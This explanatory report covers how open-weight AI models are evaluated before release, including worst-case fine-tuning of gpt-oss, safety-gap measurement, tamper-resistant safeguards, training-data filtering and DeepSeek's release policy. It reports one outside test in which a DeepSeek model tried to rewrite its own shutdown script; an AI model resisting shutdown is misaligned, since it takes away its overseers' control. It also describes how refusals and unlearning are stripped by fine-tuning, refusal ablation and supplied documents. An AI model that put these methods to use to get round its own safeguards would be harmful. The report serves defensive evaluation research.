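Tse and colleagues use a simpler scheme, which runs from ordinary users through skilled developers and professional teams to well-resourced actors. A professional team, for example, can retrain the whole model and build an agent around it, which is software that lets the model carry out long tasks with tools. Skill and money rise together in this scheme, so it has no obvious place for Zhang's microbiologist. It works better for deciding how strong an attack to simulate. Since one capable team can publish its modified model for everyone else, the evaluator should simulate the strongest actor likely to do so. Zhang's attributes are more useful for designing the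 test itself, though the evidence behind them is uneven. His levels for time, for instance, combine two different kinds of data, on how long terrorists planned their attacks and how long hackers stayed undetected inside a network.

OpenAI's imagined attacker ranks near the top of both schemes. Wallace and colleagues assumed technical experts who could collect specialised training data, had strong infrastructure for further training, and could spend a seven-figure sum in US dollars on computing. These experts were assumed to be unable to build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, since anyone who could would not need to download it. Zhang cites a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. The budget OpenAI assumed was therefore generous for a terrorist cell but well within reach of a government or a large criminal organisation.

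### How the assumed budget changes the answer

OpenAI tested gpt-oss on capture-the-flag challenges, which are security exercises where the solver has to find a piece of hidden text by, for example, breaking into a website or decoding a file. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them at least once. They reached this number by extending a curve fitted to a smaller number of attempts, using the formula

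success rate = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ, where *m* = *k*ᵅ.

Here *p* is the chance of success on one attempt, *k* is the number of attempts, and α measures how much each new attempt adds. If α is 1, every attempt is independent. If α is lower, the model tends to repeat its mistakes, and *k* attempts are equivalent to only *m* independent ones. For a made-up example, suppose *p* is 20%. The success rate passes 75% on the seventh attempt if the attempts are independent, but not until the 39th if α is 0.5.

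An attacker with a large computing budget, working on private machines, could make 367 attempts to find vulnerabilities in public code. Someone who has broken into a company's live network probably couldn't make that many, because each failure risks alerting the defenders. The same weights can therefore look dangerous or fairly harmless depending on how many attempts evaluators assume an attacker can make. Zhang also cites work by the UK AI Security Institute that found models succeeded at cyber tasks more often when they could generate more text, and argues that evaluators with small budgets have been underestimating attackers.

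### Removing refusals for the test

Once the evaluators have chosen an attacker, they need a helpful-only version of the model, trained to comply with every request. With this version, they can tell whether the original model fails to give dangerous help because it refuses or because it lacks the ability. OpenAI's version refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The GPQA score matters because careless retraining can damage a model's general abilities, and evaluators could then mistake the damage for a lack of dangerous knowledge.

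OpenAI reported results for this version and the fully fine-tuned one separately, to show how much of an improvement came from removing refusals and how much from additional training. In biology, removing refusals and using a web browser accounted for most of the gain. In cybersecurity, removing refusals made no difference because the original gpt-oss had never refused a request in those tests.

A developer that runs this test creates the kind of model it is worried about. Wallace and colleagues kept the modified weights private and described their training only in outline. They argued that the benefit of disclosing the method outweighed the small amount of help it might give an attacker.

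### Training for the risk area and adding tools

An attacker might also try to make the model better at the harmful task itself. OpenAI simulated this mainly with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. For biology, the company used a mixture of public and internal datasets, some of which a novice would lack the expertise to assemble. It also trained the model to search the web while working on a problem.

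For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, including high-school and college-level ones. It kept the professional-level challenges out of training and used them for the final test. Otherwise, a high score might only show that the model had memorised the answers. The model also had web access, and people publish solutions to these challenges, so OpenAI blocked the sites that carried them and saw no cheating through the browser.

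Even after training with a browser, the cyber model did not try to search in 74% of cases, and searching turned up something useful only 4% of the time. OpenAI also tried training the model on another model's successful solutions and having it choose the best of several possible next steps, but neither method added more than four percentage points. Most failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools, and abandoning promising approaches too soon, and had little to do with security knowledge. More security exercises were unlikely to fix these problems, because gpt-oss had already been trained extensively on general tasks of this kind.

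### Choosing baselines and human comparisons

Wallace and colleagues gave marginal risk more weight than OpenAI had in its earlier releases, because a developer can do little after an open release. Their open-weight baselines were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They added Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial service apparently built on DeepSeek R1, to estimate what an open model could do with a browser. The closed baseline was OpenAI's o3.

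In biology, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a helpful-only version of o3, which the public could not use. It treated this version as an upper estimate of what an attacker could get from the public o3 through jailbreaks or by breaking a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. This choice favours release because it may set the baseline too high. If o3's safeguards worked even moderately well, attackers were getting less from the public version than the helpful-only version could provide, and gpt-oss without refusals might have given them more than they already had. The comparison is therefore better evidence that gpt-oss fell below an absolute level of danger than that it added little to what attackers could already do.

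Human scores help interpret benchmark results, but "better than an expert" can refer to very different standards. For one of OpenAI's tests, the expert baseline was the 80th-percentile score, and for another it was the answer most experts chose. The average expert scored 22% on the original version of a virology test that OpenAI also used, so a model could beat that average and still get most questions wrong.

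The most careful human comparison was for TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI introduced in the study. Scientists with PhDs wrote down laboratory procedures that they had carried out themselves and that were not available online, then wrote questions about what happens when someone performs a step incorrectly. After checks, 52 procedures remained. Twelve other PhD-level experts answered one question on each to provide a human baseline. Such material is hard to memorise, and it tests practical know-how that laboratory workers rarely write down.

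### What the fine-tuned gpt-oss could do

The four biology tests gave a mixed picture. The table compares the fine-tuned model with human experts, o3 and the open-weight rivals.

| Test | Task | Against experts | Against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Answer long questions about creating a biological threat | Above their score of about 20% | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
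| Tacit Knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on unwritten expertise | Expert consensus scores 80% | One point better | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Find errors in laboratory procedures | Below the 80th-percentile expert, who scores 54% | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Diagnose errors in unpublished procedures | Below the 80th-percentile expert | Worse | Clearly better than all three |

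The fine-tuned gpt-oss was strong on written knowledge but weaker at troubleshooting failed experiments, even though OpenAI had trained it specifically for that. Wallace and colleagues also compared the released gpt-oss with rival open-weight models, all without a browser. On most of the tests, at least one rival already matched it or came close.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, collaborated with OpenAI on four further tests:

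- **Human Pathogen Capabilities Test:** knowledge needed to work with selected pathogens.
- **Molecular Biology Capabilities Test:** 200 questions on basic laboratory methods.
- **Virology Capabilities Test:** practical problems in virology. Since gpt-oss cannot process images, OpenAI used the 101 questions that do not need them.
- **World-Class Biology:** 70 open questions on expertise that only a few specialists possess.

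On average, the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 percentage points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio's analysis.

In cybersecurity, fine-tuning slightly raised the score on professional challenges, but by too little to rule out chance. No version of gpt-oss scored higher than o3. OpenAI also tested the models in five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker has to chain several steps together. No model, including o3, completed any of them without hints. OpenAI had no human scores for these tests but expected a security professional could solve all five.

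OpenAI compared these results with the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to classify dangerous capabilities. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below this level, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase publicly available biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. This finding contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

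### How well the evidence supports that conclusion

OpenAI fine-tuned its own model but tested the rival open-weight models without similar training, so the comparison underestimates what an attacker could get from DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking. This strengthens the case for releasing gpt-oss, because equal treatment would probably have narrowed or reversed gpt-oss's lead. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that most of the differences in set-up favoured their model. But the study did not show how dangerous the rivals could be if an attacker fine-tuned them. If all of the models could have been trained past a red line, a finding that gpt-oss was only slightly more capable would have offered little reassurance.

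The cyber evaluation has a larger gap because o3 was its only baseline. The results suggest that gpt-oss was not very good at hacking by 2025 standards, but they don't show whether it was better or worse than the open-weight models attackers already had. The study therefore cannot support a claim about marginal risk in cybersecurity.

The tests are also proxies. Most of the biology questions are harmless, and OpenAI chose them because they cover steps where a weapons project might get stuck. A model that correctly explains a failed experiment in writing may still not help a novice succeed in a laboratory, while one that fails a written test might help someone over many rounds of conversation. A human uplift trial comes closer to testing OpenAI's definition of High, because it compares people with and without a model. In a March 2026 trial that Zhang describes, novices with access to several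 leading models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices with only internet search. That trial also measured answers to questions rather than laboratory work. The gpt-oss study did not include a human uplift trial.

OpenAI also chose and ran most of the tests, classified o3 and decided to release the model. Its own Safety Advisory Group reviewed the fine-tuning tests, and it invited comments from outsiders, including METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, and several of them improved the study. After METR asked for training data more like ProtocolQA, OpenAI added laboratory procedures with errors inserted by o3. OpenAI also replaced an earlier version of ProtocolQA that had overstated the models' performance, and retested every model.

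METR's influence had limits, however. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed its account before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions, though it removed, at OpenAI's request, a reference to an earlier draft of the study.

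The most important recommendation that OpenAI did not fully adopt was to publish clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI told METR that it had fixed internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not disclose them, its reasons for choosing them or the procedure it had followed. The criteria matter because the case for release depends heavily on o3. METR describes o3 as close to the High threshold, and o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of the four biology tests OpenAI used at the time. A model that performs about as well as o3 is therefore also close to the threshold, and outsiders cannot tell how close without the criteria. Because nobody can reverse the release, OpenAI should have stated how large a safety margin it required and shown that gpt-oss met it.

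METR notes that OpenAI's threat model excluded malicious use of improvements made by legitimate developers. For example, a biology company might retrain gpt-oss extensively for drug discovery, spend more than OpenAI assumed, and publish the result. A malicious user could then download a model that is more capable in dangerous areas, without paying for the retraining. A developer that expects companies to build on its weights should probably include this case in its threat model.

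None of this shows that releasing gpt-oss was a mistake. The study's main strength is that OpenAI tried hard to make its own model look dangerous and still found only small improvements over what was already available. This is good evidence for the narrow claim that gpt-oss was not a large step beyond other open-weight models in biology in August 2025. It is weaker evidence that gpt-oss was safely below the High level, because that claim depends on thresholds OpenAI has not disclosed.

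### Which baselines are out of date

A developer cannot now reuse these comparisons. Newer models from the same developers have superseded DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, and stronger open-weight models were available within months. According to Zhang, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, released in December 2025, outscored OpenAI's GPT-5, the successor to o3, on many well-known reasoning benchmarks. Kimi K2.5 followed in January 2026 with the best results recorded at the time for agentic web search and browsing. The browsing result is especially relevant because browsing was one of the two main sources of improvement in OpenAI's biology model. An attacker in 2026 can download a model that already browses well and skip that part of the training.

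These are general benchmarks, so they do not prove that newer open-weight models would beat o3 on the biology tests. The evidence that they have overtaken it is stronger in cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in July 2026. If so, they roughly matched closed models from the previous winter, which was months after OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. Every model failed in the cyber ranges, but that result also reflects the models of 2025, and OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face's real servers.

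Human baselines last longer, because the experts' scores stay the same as models improve. But their value still depends on the quality of the test, and a model can learn published questions and answers during training. A developer planning a release now would need to run the human-comparison tests on its own fine-tuned model and replace all five AI baselines with the strongest models available. Wallace and colleagues warned about the cumulative effect of successive releases, and said that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models could reach the High level.

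### Measuring the safety gap

Most developers and nearly all academic researchers cannot afford a seven-figure attack on every new model. A cheaper method is to measure how much dangerous capability the safeguards hide. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) provides software for testing an open-weight model's dangerous capabilities before and after removing its safeguards. The difference between the two results is the safety gap. For example, a hypothetical model that gives useful answers to 5% of dangerous questions as released and 60% without its safeguards has a gap of 55 percentage points.

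The toolkit's developers applied it to models of different sizes from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 families. The gap widened with model size, and the larger models showed much higher dangerous capabilities without safeguards. A likely explanation is that refusal training can keep the scores of small and large models similarly low, but a larger model has more dangerous knowledge that can surface when the safeguards are removed. If so, tests that leave the safeguards in place become more misleading as models become more dangerous.

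The method used to remove the safeguards also affects the result. In the toolkit's experiments, fine-tuning them away sometimes made the answers worse, while a technique called refusal ablation did not. An evaluator who uses only fine-tuning could blame poor answers on a lack of knowledge and underestimate the model. It is safer to try more than one method and report the highest score.

The safety gap is a narrower measure than the one in the gpt-oss study. It covers the information a model will already provide once its refusals are removed, but not what the model could do with additional training or better tools. A small gap might mean that the model has no dangerous information to provide or that its safeguards never worked, so evaluators need to report both scores as well as the difference. Still, the measurement is inexpensive enough to repeat, and Tse and colleagues want developers to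 use such findings before training begins. A developer planning a larger model should expect a wider gap and consider it when deciding the model's size and how much to invest in safety training.

### Towards a common tampering test

Besides fine-tuning a model, people can compress it to run on cheaper hardware, merge it with another model, remove parts of its network, or alter its internal signals while it runs. Any of these changes can weaken its safety behaviour. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng et al., 2026) presents a framework for systematically testing models under fine-tuning and other kinds of tampering. It grew out of an earlier project, SafeTuneBed.

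Casper and colleagues reviewed that earlier project and the Safety Gap Toolkit and found that neither covered the full range of possible changes. They also identified problems that more software alone will not solve. A small change in the training settings can decide whether an attack works. Researchers measure the effort behind an attack in different units, such as training steps, computing power or the amount of text, which makes their results hard to compare. Nobody yet knows which attacks an evaluator has to try and which are redundant, and trying every combination would be impractical.

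Until there is an agreed set of attacks, a developer can choose a weak one, report that the model withstood it, and truthfully claim to have done a tampering evaluation. Casper and colleagues warn that the lack of common tests could encourage developers to add superficial safeguards to improve their scores. For now, the best protection is for the developer to state its assumed attacker, budget and methods before testing, so that outsiders can judge whether the attack was serious. Zhang would also put these statements in a public, time-stamped register, as economists do for their trials.

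Developers also have to decide how long a result remains valid. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts after any important change to a model's training data, later-stage training, architecture, tools or release method. A developer that tests a model for use through an API and then decides to publish the weights would therefore need new tests, even if the model had not changed.

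## Judging whether safeguards survive in the weights

If worst-case tests show that an attacker could get too much dangerous help from a model, the developer can change the model before publishing it. Filters and account bans stay on the developer's servers, so the change has to be in the weights. The developer can leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data or train the finished model to resist later changes. In both cases, the model may pass every safety test at release and fail them a week later, after someone has fine-tuned it. Evaluators therefore need to measure tamper resistance, or how well a safeguard survives such changes.

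### Two ways to build in a safeguard

In data filtering, the developer removes documents on subjects such as making viruses more infectious from the training text before training begins. An attacker would then have to teach the model that knowledge from the beginning, rather than revive it. Casper and colleagues add that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it, which favours acting early. The drawback is that a developer may discover that its filter was faulty only at the end of a long training run, and then have to start again.

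Other methods work on the finished model. Unlearning trains a model to lose specific knowledge, and tamper-resistant training tries to make the lost ability hard to restore. Tse and colleagues say that undoing the safeguard should ideally take an effort closer to full retraining than to a little fine-tuning.

Circuit breaking is one of the stronger methods of this kind. Developers run harmful and harmless text through the model and record its internal activity, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. They then train small sets of extra weights that leave the activity on harmless text unchanged but push the activity on harmful text in an unrelated direction, so that later layers can't use it. Some developers add latent adversarial training, in which they disturb the internal activity to provoke bad answers and train the model to resist this. Developers can apply either method to an existing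 model without paying for a new training run.

### What a durability test has to report

The claim that a safeguard "resists fine-tuning" means little without four details: the type of attack, the number of training steps, the amount of data, and how much of the suppressed ability came back. A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a batch of text. Evaluators can express the last detail as a share:

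recovery = (score after the attack − score before it) ÷ (score of an unprotected model − score before the attack)

Suppose an unprotected model scores 45% on a test of dangerous knowledge (all figures here are invented). The protected version scores 27% before an attack and 36% after it, so the attack has recovered half of the 18 points that the safeguard removed. If the same attack had stopped after a tenth of the steps, the score might have been 28%, and the developer could have reported that its safeguard withstood the attack.

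The easiest way to make a safeguard look strong is to stop testing early, but testing a narrow range of attacks can have the same effect. For example, circuit breaking holds up fairly well when evaluators disturb a model's internal activity, but it fails quickly when they fine-tune the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. A report that covered only the disturbances would be accurate but would mislead readers about how well the safeguard withstands other attacks.

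Poor test questions can distort the result in either direction. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on weapons-related biology. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing among four choices. A model that had learned this trick would score far higher than its knowledge of biology warranted. They therefore dropped every question that three other language models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868. They also prepared a harder 1,076-question version, in which the model never sees the choices together and evaluators measure the probability it assigns to each answer separately.

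### Why safeguards added after training tend to fail

Safeguards added to a finished model have a poor record of withstanding attack. Attackers could undo the methods available in 2025 within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, and often fewer. Tse and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers broke leading unlearning methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten examples unrelated to the forbidden subject. Those researchers also broke the methods by editing particular directions in the model's internal activity. Refusal training is no harder to remove, and an attacker can even get the protected model to write the few harmful examples needed to remove it.

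The ten unrelated examples contained no dangerous knowledge, so they can't have taught the model any. The knowledge must still have been in the weights, and the unlearning method had only blocked access to it. Fine-tuning on harmless text takes little compute and can therefore be used early to check whether a safeguard has removed knowledge or hidden it. Evaluators should probably do this before running more elaborate tests.

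Stronger tamper-resistant training has its own problems. O'Brien and colleagues left one well-known method out of their comparison because it was expensive and hard to run reliably. Earlier tests had also found that fine-tuning could still undo its protections, and that the method made the model less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. Evaluators need to check for such damage here too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this research promising but says such methods are hard to make robust.

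### The Deep Ignorance experiment

O'Brien and colleagues, mainly at the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether filtering the training data works better. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (short pieces of text). One model was trained on all the data and the others on filtered versions of it, so any difference between them should come from the filter.

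To build the filter, the team had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. The filter flagged any training document that contained at least two of these terms. The strong version discarded every flagged document, 8.42% of those in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. A weaker version sent the documents flagged in the final stage to a small classifier, which restored those on ordinary biology and cut the loss there to 4.96%. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. Both versions discarded much harmless text because the team preferred this to missing dangerous text.

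The filtered models contained much less knowledge of the hazardous topics and did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated tests. The team then attacked the filtered models.

| Detail of the attack | What the team did |
|---|---|
| Type | Fine-tuning on hazardous biology text, in two runs that changed all the weights and two that trained small add-on weights |
| Steps | About 10,000 |
| Data | 305 million tokens, from two passes through the same collection |
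| Hardware and time | Two Nvidia H200 processors for about 17 hours |
| Result | Substantial resistance throughout, lasting more than ten times as long as the safeguards added after training |

This attack used more steps than any in the earlier studies the team compared. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not raise the filtered models' scores, but it quickly made circuit breaking ineffective. That is what one would expect if the filtered models really lacked the knowledge.

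The team also tried a more aggressive approach, teaching the models false biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous documents to include errors, then added the altered documents to the final stage of training. This often raised the models' scores instead of lowering them, perhaps because even wrong biology made the models better at guessing the answers.

The experiment is strong evidence that filtering outlasts safeguards added later, but much weaker evidence about how long it would protect a model near the frontier. The attack took about 34 processor-hours, a tiny effort compared with the seven-figure budget OpenAI assumed for an attacker on gpt-oss, although the model was also much smaller. The experiment ended at ten thousand steps, and a determined group could continue. The models were also weak to begin with. The team stopped training them once they scored about 50% on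 the original WMDP-Bio questions, only a little above what the longest-answer trick would score.

### Supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt

An attacker can supply the missing knowledge in the prompt instead of training it back into the weights. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, again with Claude's help, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. When they included the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. Filtering had removed the facts from the models but not their ability to read and use a document.

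Circuit breaking helped here because it interferes with how the model handles the subject, wherever the information comes from. Models with both safeguards resisted a wider range of attacks than models with either one alone. But no model withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied abstract, and anyone who downloads the weights can do both. An evaluator who only tests each attack separately will miss this failure.

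The team argues that if a search tool can find the dangerous passage, a person can find it too, so the model adds little. This is persuasive for a single fact but less so for a long project, where the model might help by finding, comparing and applying dozens of papers that a novice could not follow. Since browsing helped OpenAI's fine-tuned gpt-oss so much, an evaluator should give a filtered model a browser before concluding that it lacks dangerous knowledge. Filtering also protects less as models get better at using what they read.

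### Why halving the data did little for gpt-oss

OpenAI had no such success when it reduced the biology in gpt-oss's training data. It reused a filter for hazardous material from GPT-4o and, separately, cut several biology-related datasets to about half their size. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that did about as well on general science and mathematics but was trained without the same cut. They trained away o4-mini's refusals with the same data they had used for gpt-oss. If the cut had mattered, gpt-oss should have done worse on biology, but it did about as well, so they concluded that the cut had no substantial effect.

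Both findings can be true, because halving a dataset is very different from removing a subject. If a fact appeared in 40 documents, for example, halving the dataset would leave about 20, and a large model may need only a few of them to learn it. OpenAI thinned out several datasets, while O'Brien and colleagues searched all of theirs and deleted every flagged document. Model size may also matter. The larger gpt-oss has about 17 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering. It is also unclear how far a model can work out dangerous knowledge from harmless text that passes a filter.

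O'Brien and colleagues isolated the effect better than OpenAI did, because they trained matching models with and without the filter. OpenAI compared two different products, so other differences between them could have hidden a modest effect. OpenAI's comparison also concerned the halving, so it provides little evidence about the filter for hazardous material.

Wallace and colleagues found that removing half of the biology text barely reduced the model's performance, and inferred that an attacker who adds more such text may barely improve it. That inference is reasonable for the kind of text OpenAI halved, but it does not extend to material that a filter removed completely, because the model has more to learn from it.

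A third experiment falls between these results. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data, then trained models from scratch. The filter cut the models' above-chance accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%, and the models kept their useful skills. Much of the harmful knowledge remained, since a model that would have scored 15 points above chance without the filter would still score about 10 points above it.

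Evidence at larger scale has been slow to arrive. Tse and colleagues, writing in 2026, rank filtering among the most durable defences, but the studies they cite all date from 2025. A newer approach, published by Anthropic in July 2026, trains selected abilities into separate modules so that the developer can withhold the dangerous ones at release. A company could keep the full model for vetted users and publish a version without those modules, but so far the approach has worked only at small scale. Developers who filter the training data of much larger models seldom say how much text they removed or how they checked the result, which makes it hard to learn from their experience.

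### Why cyber skills are harder to filter

Filtering training data works best when a developer can leave out a whole subject. Casper and colleagues find that removing an entire field of science or engineering is a more durable safeguard than removing a niche topic or a tendency such as toxicity. Few customers will notice if a model knows little about enhancing pathogens. But a developer that sells its model to programmers can't leave out software, and understanding how a program works provides much of the knowledge needed to break it.

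*CyberDualEval* (2026), a benchmark for the cyber skills of language models, shows how close defence and attack can be. Each task gives an AI agent the code of a vulnerable program and a description of the flaw. In one phase, the agent has to write a proof of concept, a small demonstration that the flaw is real. In another, it gets the same material but has to turn the flaw into an attack, for instance by stealing private information. Some proofs of concept are far from a usable attack and others are close to one, so the benchmark rates each task by how close it is instead of labelling all proofs of concept safe or unsafe.

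A developer filtering documents has the same difficulty with less information. Defenders use proof-of-concept exploits to confirm a flaw and check that a repair works. Removing them all makes the model worse at defence, but keeping them all teaches it much of what an attacker needs.

Even perfect filtering of the training data would leave a model's general skills in place. Weak general skills explained most of gpt-oss's failures in security exercises, and ordinary improvements in coding models should strengthen those skills. Attackers can also train a filtered model through trial and error, without the missing documents, because a computer shows immediately whether an attempted break-in worked, whereas in biology that feedback comes from a laboratory. OpenAI gained little from this kind of training with gpt-oss, so it may not work, but evaluators should include it when testing a filtered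 cyber model.

### What Tencent and Alibaba changed

Several Chinese developers tried filtering anyway in late 2026, after their government proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). Moonshot reduced the offensive abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, and Tencent and Alibaba followed in November.

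Tencent released Hy4 on 4 November and said it had limited the model's cybersecurity training to defensive uses, such as finding and repairing flaws. Reports conflict on what it removed. According to The Straits Times' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*, the company filtered out exploit development, reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) and penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system). Xataka's *Tencent acaba de lanzar una nueva IA* says Hy4 kept knowledge of reverse engineering and penetration testing for analysis, and lost only the material on exploiting flaws. The difference matters because Hugging Face's investigators needed a model that could do reverse engineering, and attackers rely on it too.

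Tencent's own security specialists tested Hy4 and found no sign that it posed higher risks in helping people break into software or bypass protections, according to Sunil and Baptista's *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*. The article doesn't say what the specialists compared Hy4 with, and it names no outside tester. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Tencent Hy4*, Tencent promised to publish a report on its safety tests together with the weights, which it planned to release within days.

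A low hacking score would not by itself show that the filter worked, because Hy4 may just be less capable overall. It scored 44.4 on a test of general command-line tasks, according to Tencent figures reported by Xataka, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, which also has reduced offensive abilities, scored 66.8. To separate the two explanations, Tencent would need an unfiltered version of the same model. It may have something close, because it had already put the weights of an early version online, according to its page for *Hy4 Preview*. If Tencent applied the filter only to the final model, outsiders could compare the two versions, though attackers could also keep using the preview.

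Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, which followed on 16 November, is a closed model, so fine-tuning by strangers is not yet a concern. Alibaba says it removed data that would strengthen attacks and kept data for finding, verifying and repairing flaws. Its internal experts concluded that the model had become substantially better at defence and safer against offensive use, according to ABC Color's *Alibaba presenta su nuevo modelo de IA, Qwen4-Max* (2026). The company also reported that the model beat its predecessor on a test of writing secure code, which does not measure the ability to attack. La Opinión's *Alibaba presenta Qwen4-Max, un modelo de IA con nuevas barreras de seguridad* notes that nobody had independently verified these results. Whether the safeguards survive fine-tuning will matter when Alibaba publishes the smaller open-weight Qwen4 models it plans, according to Kiến Thức's *Alibaba phát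 hành rộng rãi mô hình AI Qwen4-Max*. Tests of the large closed model will not show whether the smaller ones are safe to release.

Xiaojian Li, the founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing attack material from training data balances cost and effectiveness well but is "not perfect". An outside team with the weights could measure how far it falls short. The team would fine-tune the model on public guides to exploiting software, give it practice exercises and a browser, and record its score after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 steps. It would then do the same with an unfiltered model of similar general ability. If the filtered model caught up within a few hundred steps, the filter would have delayed an attacker by an afternoon. If it still trailed after 10,000 steps, Tencent or Alibaba would have the first good evidence that filtering can limit cyber skills in a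 large model.

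## Deciding to release, delay or withhold the weights

Tests can show what an attacker could get from a model and how long its safeguards would last, but someone still has to decide how to act on the results. Besides publishing or withholding the weights, a developer can sell access through an API first and publish later, release a weaker version, or begin by giving access to a few outsiders it trusts.

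Chinese developers used to make this decision privately. In 2025 a person familiar with the matter said DeepSeek was testing its models for frontier risks, according to South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says*, but Chinese companies did not publish such results. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of the rules it will use to make this decision from test results.

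### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek's policy covers four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical or biological harm, manipulation of people (such as through large-scale deception), and loss of control, which includes a model copying or improving itself without human direction. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) gives the fullest account of how the policy works. In each area, DeepSeek will compare a new model with the strongest model anyone can download at the time and with the leading closed models available through an API, then assign it a level from L1 to L3. DeepSeek does not use an overall ranking, because a model with mediocre general scores could still lead in one dangerous skill.

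| Level | Ability in the risk area | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | An analysis of the model against the company's red lines, measures to reduce the risk, a test without guardrails, consideration of a staged release, and approval by an ethics committee |
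| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Committee approval and a red-line analysis that shows a sufficient safety margin, with a written internal record |

A single L3 rating puts the whole model under the strictest rule. This is unavoidable because a developer cannot withhold a model's virology capabilities and release the rest.

The safety margin is the distance between the risk that remains after protective measures and the level DeepSeek considers unacceptable (Exame, 2026). If DeepSeek can't show a sufficient margin for an L3 model, it may delay the release, substitute another version or limit some of the model's abilities, according to Inc. Russia. It may still offer the model on its own servers. DeepSeek approves the hosted service and the weights separately, so approval of the service does not authorise release of the weights.

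DeepSeek has not closed any particular model and says it remains committed to open weights, but the policy is a real change. In July 2026 its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that openness was an unshakeable principle that applied even to the strongest models, according to Russian retellings quoted in AiF's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой*. Five months later, DeepSeek may hold back its strongest models.

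### Who tests and who approves

A new ethics committee has to approve the weights of any L2 or L3 model. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that the committee must have at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can also invite outside experts. According to ChinaTechNews, the teams that run safety evaluations must be independent of those that manage releases.

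This separation prevents the most obvious conflict of interest, in which people with a launch date to meet test their own product. It doesn't extend to the final decision, because product and management staff can sit on the approval committee and outsiders attend only by invitation.

The test without guardrails should be the committee's most useful evidence. Since a downloaded copy runs without the filters on DeepSeek's servers, the company will switch them off and test the model again in all four areas. In an outside evaluation by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of cases without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with them.

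As ChinaTechNews and TechNode describe it, though, this test is weaker than the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. DeepSeek removes the safeguards around the model, whereas OpenAI also trained the model itself not to refuse. Without that training, a model can still refuse to answer, as the released gpt-oss did, and its score is then a poor measure of its knowledge. If DeepSeek only switches off its filters, the committee will see a lower bound on the danger and may mistake it for the worst case.

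### An invented model, area by area

Suppose DeepSeek has finished a new model and scored its dangerous abilities from 0 to 100. All the figures here are invented.

| Risk area | Strongest open-weight model | Leading closed model | New model | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 58 | 75 | 63 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological | 47 | 55 | 54 | L2 |
| Manipulation | 50 | 60 | 44 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 35 | 50 | 35 | L2 |

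The cyber result is easy to classify because the model falls well inside the L2 range. The manipulation result is less certain than it looks because it depends on what the evaluators measured. A model could be unremarkable at changing one person's mind in a conversation but very good at running a thousand fake accounts.

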